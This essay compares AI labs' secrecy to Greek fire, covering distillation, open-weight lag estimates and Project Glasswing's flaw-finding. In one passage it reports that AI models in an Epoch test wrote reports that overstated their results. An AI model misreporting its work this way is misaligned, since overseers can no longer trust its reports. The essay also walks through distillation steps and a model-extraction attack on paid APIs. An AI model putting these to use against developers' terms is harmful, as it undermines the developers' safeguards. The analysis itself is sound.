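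Companies also disclose information because they need money and trust. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic had done so by late November. Investors want to know what they are buying, and customers want test results, speeds and prices. Competitors can learn something about a company's costs from its prices. If Anthropic can sell a million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Fable 5.2's output for $40 without making a loss, producing them costs it no more than $40. The Byzantine navy had no reason to publish anything comparable.

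The demand for safety gives even more people access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk-assessment teams. These evaluators could catch dangers that the company has missed or played down. They will also learn things that competitors would like to know, and will presumably move to other jobs one day, taking that knowledge with them.

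Anthropic's December figures were a deliberate disclosure of this kind. Developers had treated pretraining loss as one of their most sensitive secrets until Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published his company's record in November as part of a proposal for common limits on AI development. Kaplan responded with a similar disclosure. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that revealing how much computing power the company used would hurt it competitively, but thought the issue too important to keep quiet about. Rivals who read the figures learn that methods this efficient exist, and so have good reason to look for them, even though the figures don't reveal the methods.

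### The government as a second gatekeeper

The Byzantine government kept the secret of Greek fire. The United States government does not own the leading AI models, but since June 2026 it has had a growing say in who may use them.

An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Then, on 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw them. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. Developers that saw Anthropic lose its best models for 19 days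 are unlikely to regard the next request as entirely voluntary.

Critics disagree about what is wrong with the order. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objects that it rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rule-making. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, objects that a workable system of oversight is not mandatory. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* raises the more practical question of whether developers will get enough in return for handing over their models. All three could be right, since an official with wide discretion can be strict with one company and lenient with another.

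The framework is secret. Conner lists basic questions that the public cannot answer, such as which models the framework covers and whether a participating developer may also share a model with other governments. The Information, a technology news site, reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Constantine VII, by contrast, wanted every foreign envoy to know that the Byzantines had a rule against sharing Greek fire.

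The Commerce Department could recall Anthropic's models only because Anthropic had never released their weights and could stop serving them. No such recall is possible with an open-weight model, although Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help if officials apply them at the right points. The new check also applies at the moment of release. If the framework follows the wording of the order, models that companies use only internally, which are now the strongest, may never undergo that check.

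### How a rival can learn from the answers

None of these precautions hide a model's ordinary answers, because the developer sells them. In distillation, a rival collects those answers and trains another model on them. The original model is usually called the teacher, and the one trained on its answers is called the student.

The rival starts with a student model that can already read and write, often an open-weight one, and draws up a large set of questions, perhaps on mathematics, programming or whatever else the student does badly. The student will learn little about subjects the questions leave out. The rival can write some questions by hand and have a model produce thousands of variations.

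A program then sends the questions to the teacher through its normal paid service and saves the replies. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a million questions of 200 tokens each would cost $1,600, and answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $80,000. The total would be less than a thousandth of the cost of the $200 million training run.

The rival then filters out refusals and wrong answers. This is easy in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result or run the code, but much harder in subjects such as history or law, where the teacher model's mistakes may get through.

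In training, the student predicts the teacher's answer to each question one token at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. If it gives the teacher's token a probability of 5 per cent, its loss at that step is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. The training program then adjusts the student's weights slightly to make that token more likely. If later adjustments raise the probability to 60 per cent, the loss falls to about 0.5. After millions of such steps, the student answers similar questions much as the teacher would.

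Finally, the rival tests the student on questions outside the collection, finds where it still fails, and asks the teacher more questions on those subjects.

The student would learn faster from the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives one word a probability of 70 per cent and another 25 per cent, the word it chooses doesn't show how close the second one came. Closed services usually reveal little or nothing of these probabilities, with good reason. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues (2024) used access to such probabilities to recover the entire final layer (the last stage of the model's calculations) of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. Ordinary paid use had revealed part of the weights themselves. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response. The rest of the weights stayed secret, and nobody has publicly shown how to extract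 a whole frontier model in this way.

### What distillation transfers well and badly

Early attempts to copy a closed model by training on its answers reproduced its style better than its knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained small open models on answers from ChatGPT. Human judges at first rated the results as competitive with ChatGPT. More careful tests showed that the small models had learned to sound confident and well organised, but had closed little of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the collected answers did not cover. The small models had at most 13 billion weights, so some may have been too small to hold ChatGPT's knowledge.

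Distillation works much better when the answers include the steps of the reasoning. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model. One with 32 billion weights then solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in an American mathematics competition. DeepSeek also trained a model of the same size by large-scale reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, and it solved 47 per cent. Distillation also took less computing power. But DeepSeek owned R1 and could read all of its reasoning, which customers of a closed service usually cannot do.

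A student is therefore likely to learn skills that show in the text, such as the steps of a proof, a style of programming or the way an agent breaks up a task. It will do worse with obscure facts, because a million answers contain only a small fraction of what a large model has read. The student may also lose the teacher's caution, since the rival has probably thrown out the refusals. A student that only imitates will seldom become much better than its teacher, so a rival that wants to take the lead still needs good methods of its own.

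### What developers do about it

OpenAI and Anthropic's terms of use restrict customers from building competing models with their models' outputs. The companies can close accounts that break these terms, but the terms are hard to enforce against a company in another country that signed up under a false name.

Developers can also make the answers less useful for training. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it showed customers a summary of the model's reasoning and hid the full version, citing competitive advantage among its reasons. Judging by DeepSeek's results, this was probably a serious obstacle to distillation. It also prevents honest customers from checking how the model reached its answer. Anthropic has gone further with Fable 5. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on the technology blog legost.in, the model's safeguards treat distillation as a sensitive topic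 alongside cybersecurity and biology, so Opus 4.8 may answer such requests instead. A rival would then be training on a weaker model's answers, although users are supposed to be told when the switch happens.

A question about a programming error looks the same whether a student, a bank or a competitor sends it, so the developer has to look for patterns across many conversations and accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, three Chinese developers, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might need in a few weeks. Unusually similar questions, or thousands of accounts sharing a means of payment, would be a better clue than the number of exchanges per account. Stricter identity checks would help too, but they would put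 off some legitimate customers, and a determined rival could buy access through a middleman.

### The accusation against Chinese developers

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal. American companies use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, so the accusation is about whose models the Chinese companies used and how they got access to them.

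Chinese officials had already defended the practice in talks with the United States in July, reportedly calling it a standard technique. According to the Reuters report *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), an unnamed US official said Washington considers the practice the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

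Each side has reasons to prefer its own answer, because if Chinese progress comes mainly from copying, American restrictions on access look more promising and Chinese engineers look less impressive. An American developer can see the questions that suspicious accounts send, but not what the rival does with the answers. The Chinese developer knows how it trained its model but has little reason to tell anyone. The cleanest test would be to train the same student model twice, with and without the American answers, and only the Chinese companies could do that.

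Public evidence about distillation favours the more modest view. The technique can quickly teach a capable student model to solve particular kinds of problem, but building the student, choosing the questions and running the training all take skill. Still, distillation could have let a Chinese developer skip some of the many costly experiments it would otherwise have needed. If the developer then publishes the student's weights, abilities that began in a closed American model become available to everyone.

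### Watching the fire and reading the answers

Every answer from an AI model is training material, and enemies who watched Greek fire burn could also learn something about how to make it. Survivors could describe the tube, the short range and the calm sea that the attackers had waited for, and anyone near the burning liquid could probably smell petroleum. The Wolfenbüttel manuscript shows that such knowledge spread. The Bulgarians at Vidin could put the fire out, and the Arabs at Thessalonica may have had an imitation.

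Even so, the observer of a sea battle was much worse placed than a distiller, who can choose questions, repeat them and receive millions of exact replies. A sailor of the Rus' saw the Byzantine fire in a few battles at most, in terrible conditions, and could not test how it behaved with cooler oil or without resin. His report then had to pass through other people before it reached anyone who could build a pump. More importantly, even after seeing the fire, somebody still had to find the oil and work out how to heat and spray it. A distiller collects the model's useful product itself, which is text, and can train a student model directly on it.

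The contrast with Greek fire is much weaker for the recipe. A customer who reads a million answers from Fable learns very little about how Anthropic trained it, and is hardly better off than a sailor who recognised the smell of petroleum. Through distillation, a rival can reproduce much of what a model does without learning its developer's methods. The developer will use those methods to build its next model, and the rival may then have to start collecting answers again.

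A developer can prevent this by refusing to sell access. The Byzantines had no such option, because Greek fire was worthless unless they used it in front of their enemies. An AI company can still profit from its best model by using it internally to do research and train its successor.

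## How long rivals take to reproduce a frontier model

Security cannot stop a competitor from independently building an equally good model. Historians cannot be sure that anyone ever reproduced Greek fire this way, but AI developers match a rival's model several times a year. Outsiders can date each match because they test almost every important model soon after release.

Most of the measurements compare closed models with open-weight ones, because publishing a model's weights makes its capabilities available to anyone with the hardware to run it.

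### Counting the days

An open-weight model's lag is the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first matched or exceeded its score on an index of ability to when its weights were published. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag using the Progress Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which puts models of different ages on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 337, and Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. The first closed model to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September, 64 days earlier.

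By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out in the previous 29 days. The lag grows by one day each day and drops when a better open-weight model comes out, so the average depends on which days are counted. If a new open-weight model came out every 120 days, each 64 days behind at release, the lag would move between 64 and 184 days. The average would be about two months counting only release days and about four months counting every day.

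The best American open-weight model is Amazon's Ergo, which scored 323 when its weights came out on 1 December. Claude Fable 5 had reached that level 175 days earlier. By this count, the best American open-weight model is about six months behind the closed frontier and the best Chinese one about three. Raschka's figures for earlier models' lags at release show no clear trend: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026.

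Even for one model, the lag depends on the date and index used. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot was already selling access to the model on 23 October, which gives a lag of 52 days. That figure is better for measuring how long a rival took to reach the capability, and the 64-day figure is better for measuring how long it took until anybody could download it. On a different index from Artificial Analysis, Kimi scored 55, ahead of Fable 5.1 with 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58, so a lag on that index would run from the release of Opus 5.5 rather than Fable 5.1.

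### Why the estimates range from three months to ten

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into its Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it estimated that open-weight models had lagged behind the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 per cent range of 1.1 to 5.3 months. In May 2026 it found an average lag of four months since January. This is weak evidence that the lag had grown, because four months is well within the earlier range and Epoch had changed its procedure.

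The measured lag depends on what counts as catching up. Index scores are uncertain, so in May Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it in April 2026, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. The rule may well treat the two as level because the difference is so small. The average lag under this rule was four months, which is roughly the time until an open model might have caught up. It rose to six months when Epoch required the open model's own best estimate to be the higher one, meaning that the model had probably caught up.

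Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones on benchmarks whose questions developers cannot see. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, they were roughly four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Each lag is the time from when a closed model first passed a score threshold to when an open model did, with thresholds usually set every five percentage points. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was shortest around January 2025 and has grown since.

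Epoch says its estimate may be too low because open models do worse on private tests, and suggests that their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. The private figure could also be too high, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models on another company's servers, where a faulty set-up can lower the scores. But most real work resembles a private test in that nobody has published the questions in advance, so four months probably understates the lag in everyday use.

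The measured lag depends as much on the choice of tasks as on their secrecy. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026), assessed Kimi K3 at its launch in July 2026. It found a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months on the main Artificial Analysis index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's index, using a provisional score. Tasks for agents and short programming problems made up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 was very good at those. It was much worse at advanced mathematics, where it trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

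For misuse, the lag in cybersecurity matters more than the average lag across all subjects. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was the best open-weight model on a cybersecurity version of its index, matching the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The lag was also about seven months on a test of whether models can work out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture, so longer lags also occur outside cybersecurity.

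The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had already measured the cyber lag in July. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and on longer simulated attacks. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on the short tasks. One simulation has 32 steps across a network of about 20 computers and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives less weight to the simulations because it has few of them.

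AISI's range of four to seven months is shorter than the six to ten months it had measured for open-weight models from January to September 2025. Epoch's October figure is at the long end of the new range, but this does not show that the lag has grown again, because the two organisations use different tests. AISI cautioned that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps in cyber ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

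National comparisons give longer lags. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. Part of the difference comes from Meta's Llama models, which were American and for a long time the leading open-weight models. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) says that by early 2026 nearly all the open-weight models that people compared with the frontier came from China. Lambert builds and campaigns for open models, but he thinks claims that they are closing in on the frontier are overblown. He puts the lag at a steady six months or so and expects it to stay between six and nine.

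Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, disagree. They divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each era. They find that the time has halved with every era. It was 8.5 months for reasoning. For agents it was 4.8 months if the model to match is Claude Opus 4.5, or six if it is GPT-5.2. The trend rests on three points, and they chose the eras, models and benchmarks themselves. They also say they prefer Fable 5 for their own work, even though Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests.

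All of these lags apply to people who can afford a rack of expensive chips. Someone with a single consumer graphics card has to wait longer, but Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on one match the frontier within a year.

### The head start before release

Raschka and Epoch both warn that closed developers may have had an ability before the public saw it. If so, the true lead is the gap between the public dates, plus the time the leader kept its model private, minus the time the follower did the same.

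Anthropic's employees could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. The public got a similar model only on 9 June, when Anthropic launched Fable 5. scaling01 puts Mythos Preview at about 161 on Epoch's index and Fable 5 at 160. Counting from February instead of June raises Ergo's lag on the day of its release from 175 days to 280. The longer figure may overstate the lag, because the February version was not necessarily the one Anthropic announced, and Amazon presumably also had Ergo for some time before releasing it.

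Such delays are not new. Cloutier and colleagues note that 218 days passed between OpenAI finishing GPT-4's training and releasing the model. If leaders have always held models back for a few months, the published lags have always been too short, but a trend in them could still be real. The trend becomes misleading if the delays change. When leaders keep their best models for internal use, as Anthropic and OpenAI were doing in November 2026, rivals can appear to catch up only because the best public models have stopped improving.

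### What a follower does not have to discover

The first thing a follower learns is that the task is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which several runners managed soon after Roger Bannister first did it in 1954. After a failed experiment, it is much easier for a research team to continue if somebody else has already succeeded. For example, a small group of academics with limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Knowing that something is possible is not enough to reproduce it, however, since the Rus' saw Greek fire work and apparently never built a siphon.

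Followers can also work from published research and one another's models. Chinese developers openly build on their competitors' work. American companies publish less, but Lambert writes that people in Silicon Valley accept that researchers discuss the latest technical secrets with friends at other companies. Even without sharing code, a researcher could save a rival months by mentioning that a method stopped working at scale.

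Staff who change jobs take methods with them, and this happens in both directions between leaders and followers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn roughly $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the gap is still about twofold after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. Leaders can therefore hire away some of the people most likely to overtake them. They can also read whatever followers publish. Epoch concludes that the exchange of ideas helps both sides and is unlikely to make up for a large difference in computing power.

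Even a company that understood a new model's methods on the day of its release would have to train its own model, which might take three months. Kimi K3.1 Pro was on sale 52 days after Fable 5.1, so Moonshot had almost certainly begun the work before it could learn anything from Fable 5.1. A lag this short shows two companies doing similar work, with one a little ahead. Better secrecy about Fable 5.1 would hardly have delayed Kimi K3.1 Pro, though better secrecy about earlier models might have.

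### How much cheaper training becomes

Reaching a given level of ability requires less computing power every year, because researchers find better ways to design models, choose data and run the training. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. A model that takes *C* operations to train today would then take *C*/6ⁿ operations after *n* years. For a training run of 10²⁶ operations, this means:

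- after one year, 10²⁶ ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations;
- after two years, 10²⁶ ÷ 36 ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

At the chip speed and rental price used earlier, the cost falls from a little over $200 million to about $35 million and then to about $6 million. A well-funded start-up could afford the $6 million. If chips also become cheaper, the cost falls faster.

The same formula gives a rough idea of how long a poorer company has to wait. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. A company with a tenth of the leader's computing power can match one of the leader's models once the computing power required has fallen tenfold. If the requirement falls sixfold each year, this takes ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months.

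The measured lags are well below 15 months, so followers must have some advantage that the calculation leaves out. Distillation may be one, and Epoch guesses that it reduces a tenfold gap in computing power several-fold. Leaders may also not put their whole computing advantage into one training run, so the gap in the final run can be much less than tenfold.

Followers benefit from the sixfold gain only if they find the better methods themselves or learn them from others. A team that exactly repeated a 2026 training run in 2028 would still need 10²⁶ operations. Some followers will learn only part of what the leaders know. If their methods improve 2.45-fold a year instead of sixfold, they will need two years to match the saving in computation that a fully informed company makes in one, because 2.45 × 2.45 ≈ 6. Secrecy about methods can therefore lengthen the lag, but it cannot stop the required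 computation from falling.

MiniMax and Zhipu seem to be in this position. Epoch reports that both still use far more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. If they could freely learn the leaders' methods, they would need fewer experiments.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

The best-documented case of a rival reproducing a new kind of model began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1. It wrote out long reasoning before answering and was much better than previous models at mathematics and programming. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, DeepSeek released R1, which also reasoned at length before answering, and let anyone download its weights.

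DeepSeek had several clues about how to build a reasoning model. According to Cloutier and colleagues, every major laboratory was publishing research by mid-2024 on giving models more time to work on an answer. OpenAI had published a paper on rewarding the individual steps of a solution, and had hired Noam Brown, whose earlier programs planned ahead in games such as poker. OpenAI then released o1-preview, which confirmed that the approach worked. It hid the model's full reasoning, so DeepSeek still had to find a way to train its own model to reason.

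DeepSeek's R1 took much less computing power than OpenAI's o1. Epoch estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations in all. Its figure for o1 is ten times as high, at 4 × 10²⁵, but this is a speculative guess that assumes OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. Most of each total comes from the underlying model. GPT-4o came out about seven months before DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 is based. At a rate of sixfold a year, general progress would cut the computing power needed about threefold in seven months. The remaining factor of about three could come from DeepSeek's own ingenuity or from an error in the guess about o1.

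Whether R1 caught up depends on the measure. It matched o1-preview on the index that Raschka uses, which gives the lag of 130 days. On Cloutier and colleagues' selection of reasoning benchmarks, R1 was still 12.1 points behind o1, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with an improved version in May 2025, after 8.5 months, or about twice as long. The difference may be because the basic idea was quick to copy but making it work reliably across many kinds of problem took longer. By the time DeepSeek caught up with o1, OpenAI had released o3, so DeepSeek was behind again.

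The case supports both sides of the argument about secrecy. Despite OpenAI's precautions, a much smaller company produced a model comparable to o1 in four months. But o1 was unusually easy to reproduce. Its central idea was simple, researchers elsewhere were already working on it, and a computer could check the answers to the mathematical problems used in training. A method made up of hundreds of small improvements, each useful only with the others, would be harder to reproduce.

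### Why the lead could grow

Secrecy would do little to slow rivals if an AI model could rediscover the secret methods for them. Epoch AI tested something close to this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), which asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had prior information about the human method and still did not fully solve the task.

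This suggests that a secret method still protects its owner against rivals who have only AI models to help them. It does not show that the protection will last, since Epoch tested a single method and a large developer could spend millions of dollars instead of thousands. Human researchers could also reject bad ideas early and let the models do the rest. The newer models' advantage also suggests that a leak now spreads further than it used to, because later models learn a published method from their training data and can explain it to anyone who asks.

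A shortage of chips could hold Chinese developers back for longer than a shortage of ideas. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. Two sites are weak evidence of national totals, and Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad or smuggle them in.

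Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity (Krywko 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Publishing the weights partly solves this problem, since other companies can then run the model on their own chips, but it does not give Moonshot more chips for research. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. In April 2026, Epoch thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but was far less sure about the longer run.

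The leaders also have better AI models to help with their research. METR estimated a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic on well-specified tasks, and thought AI was probably responsible for most of it. If METR is right, the strongest internal models give their owner an advantage that rivals cannot buy. Rivals can use open-weight models or pay for public ones, but these are months older.

Customers give closed developers a further advantage. Interconnects AI's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies an area they could dominate by continuing to train a model directly on feedback from its users. A developer that runs its own service can see which answers users reject, but it gets no such information from people who run published weights on their own machines.

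None of this has yet led to an obvious runaway lead. Lambert is surprised that open models have stayed so close, given how much more money and computing power the leading American companies have. One possible reason is that ability rises slowly with computing power, so even a tenfold advantage produces only a modest improvement. Published estimates of the lag have mostly stayed between two and ten months since 2024, and the variation between methods is larger than any trend over time.

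### A lead in months and a lead in ability

On 9 November 2026, five days after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Anthropic released Fable 5.2. It scored 368 on Raschka's index, 31 points above Kimi. The lag in days had grown by only five, because Kimi still matched the same September model. Measuring only the lag would have missed a substantial improvement in the best public model's capabilities.

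The lead in ability is roughly the lag multiplied by the speed of progress. In early 2026 Epoch found an average gap of 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It also found an average lag of six months by the stricter rule, so the frontier was rising by about 16 points a year. If leaders and followers both progressed twice as fast and the lag stayed at six months, the gap would be 16 points.

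The gap grows faster if only the leader speeds up. If the leader goes from 16 points a year to 32 while the follower starts 8 points behind and continues at 16, the gap triples to 24 points after a year. The published lag rises only from six months to nine, because the follower is now where the leader was nine months earlier. But at its own speed the follower needs another 18 months to reach the leader's present level, up from six months at the start.

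Nearly all the published estimates measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. A developer deciding whether to release a dangerous model instead needs a forecast of how long rivals will take to match what it has today.

scaling01 made one in July 2026. From the trends on Epoch's index, the commentator expected Chinese models to reach the level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic had announced it. Separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai gave about nine months. The forecast already looks too long. Mythos Preview was about as good as Fable 5, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 on Raschka's index by early November, after about seven months. This is not a clean test, because the two indexes measure different things and Moonshot's models do better on some than on others. It is still a reason to doubt that the leaders had pulled away by the autumn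 of 2026, at least among models the public could use.

Cloutier and colleagues found that the time open models needed to match a frontier model roughly halved, from 8.5 months for o1 to 4.8 months for Opus 4.5. Frontier releases also sped up, however. OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 120 days on average in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the era of agents, so the first lag covered about two releases and the second nearly three. This does not prove that open models fell further behind, because each release may now be a smaller step. But followers can match an older model sooner and still be just as far behind the newest one.

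## What a temporary lead is worth

A developer that withholds a dangerous model can expect rivals to match it within months, so all it can buy is time. The case for withholding it anyway has four premises:

1. The capability is dangerous in the wrong hands.
2. Defenders can use the delay to protect people.
3. Defenders will finish before attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere.
4. Withholding the model costs less than the harm it prevents.

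A weaker version of the argument can do without the premise about finishing in time, since half-finished defences are better than none.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. The answer depends on whether attackers would have learned the same thing anyway and whether they have the skill to use it. It also depends on how many people can work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more, because a programmer can write a fix and send out any number of copies at almost no cost. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers, who had borrowed this conclusion from computer security, not to assume that it held for AI.

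Anthropic restricted a model in April 2026 mainly because the model could find software flaws, even though restriction should, by this reasoning, be hard to justify in software. Releasing a model that can find flaws in almost any program creates work for thousands of programming teams at once, whereas publishing a single flaw creates work for only one. Many of those teams will be slower than the attackers.

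### How dangerous the ability is

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, call Claude Mythos Preview the first AI model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself. They wrote for Anthropic, which profits from a reputation for powerful models. But an outside tester, the UK's AISI, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on computer networks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

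There is much less evidence of actual harm. By November, the security company VulnCheck had counted 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic had found, and knew of only two that attackers had used. Patrick Garrity, who did the count for VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), thinks this undermines Anthropic's warnings. But a successful programme would also produce a low number, because attackers have less use for a flaw that defenders found and fixed first.

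A better test is what criminals do with a similar model that anyone can use. They have had one, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, since about the end of August. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could bypass the safeguards on its predecessor, GLM-5.2. These discussions show demand for such models but are weak evidence of how much damage the models have done.

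### What the partners did with the head start

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 together with Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organisations that maintain important software so that they could repair that software before attackers had a comparable model. Participants included Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Anthropic pledged $100 million worth of free use and $4 million in donations for open-source security, according to 量子位's *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (2026). On 22 May Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, and Fable 5 went on sale 18 days later.

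Large organisations made good use of the time. In the first month, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security flaws in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to both the new model and the engineers' better methods for directing AI models and filtering the results.

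Defenders could also do a lot without the restricted model. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says they were this fast because they were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for anyone else.

### Counting the repairs

Progress was much slower in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Much of the internet depends on this software, and volunteers maintain a lot of it. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and began reporting what it found to their maintainers.

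*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported in November that Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent of the flaws they were told about. The figures come from an analysis by Garrity, who also found that the number marked as fixed had risen by only 15 since early September.

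In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) checked Garrity's analysis against Anthropic's dashboard and found a less dismal figure. Anthropic knew of patches for 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported, or about 12 per cent, but its ledger listed only 217 of them as "fixed". Neither count includes the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repair in their own products. Both critics have a commercial interest, since VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and Cornelißen runs a small AI service that looks for them.

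Some of VulnCheck's criticism goes too far. Garrity compares the 217 fixes with 37,966 findings, but that total includes every possible flaw Anthropic's models flagged, and outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them. He also treats a jump in duplicates, from two to 1,670, as a sign that others found the flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a bug that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the jump is evidence of untidy records rather than of outside discoveries.

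Even the higher count is discouraging. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches. Maintainers therefore released about 532 more patches in the next 164 days, or just under 100 a month. At that rate, the 4,458 flaws still waiting on 2 November would take almost four years to patch. The real backlog may be smaller, because some reports are mistaken and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, but it will grow as Anthropic reports more flaws.

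People have to check suspected flaws before anyone can fix them. On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) calls independent human review "the rate limiting step". Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws by October but had reviewed only about 6,000. The company now sends unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them, which moves much of the checking to volunteers.

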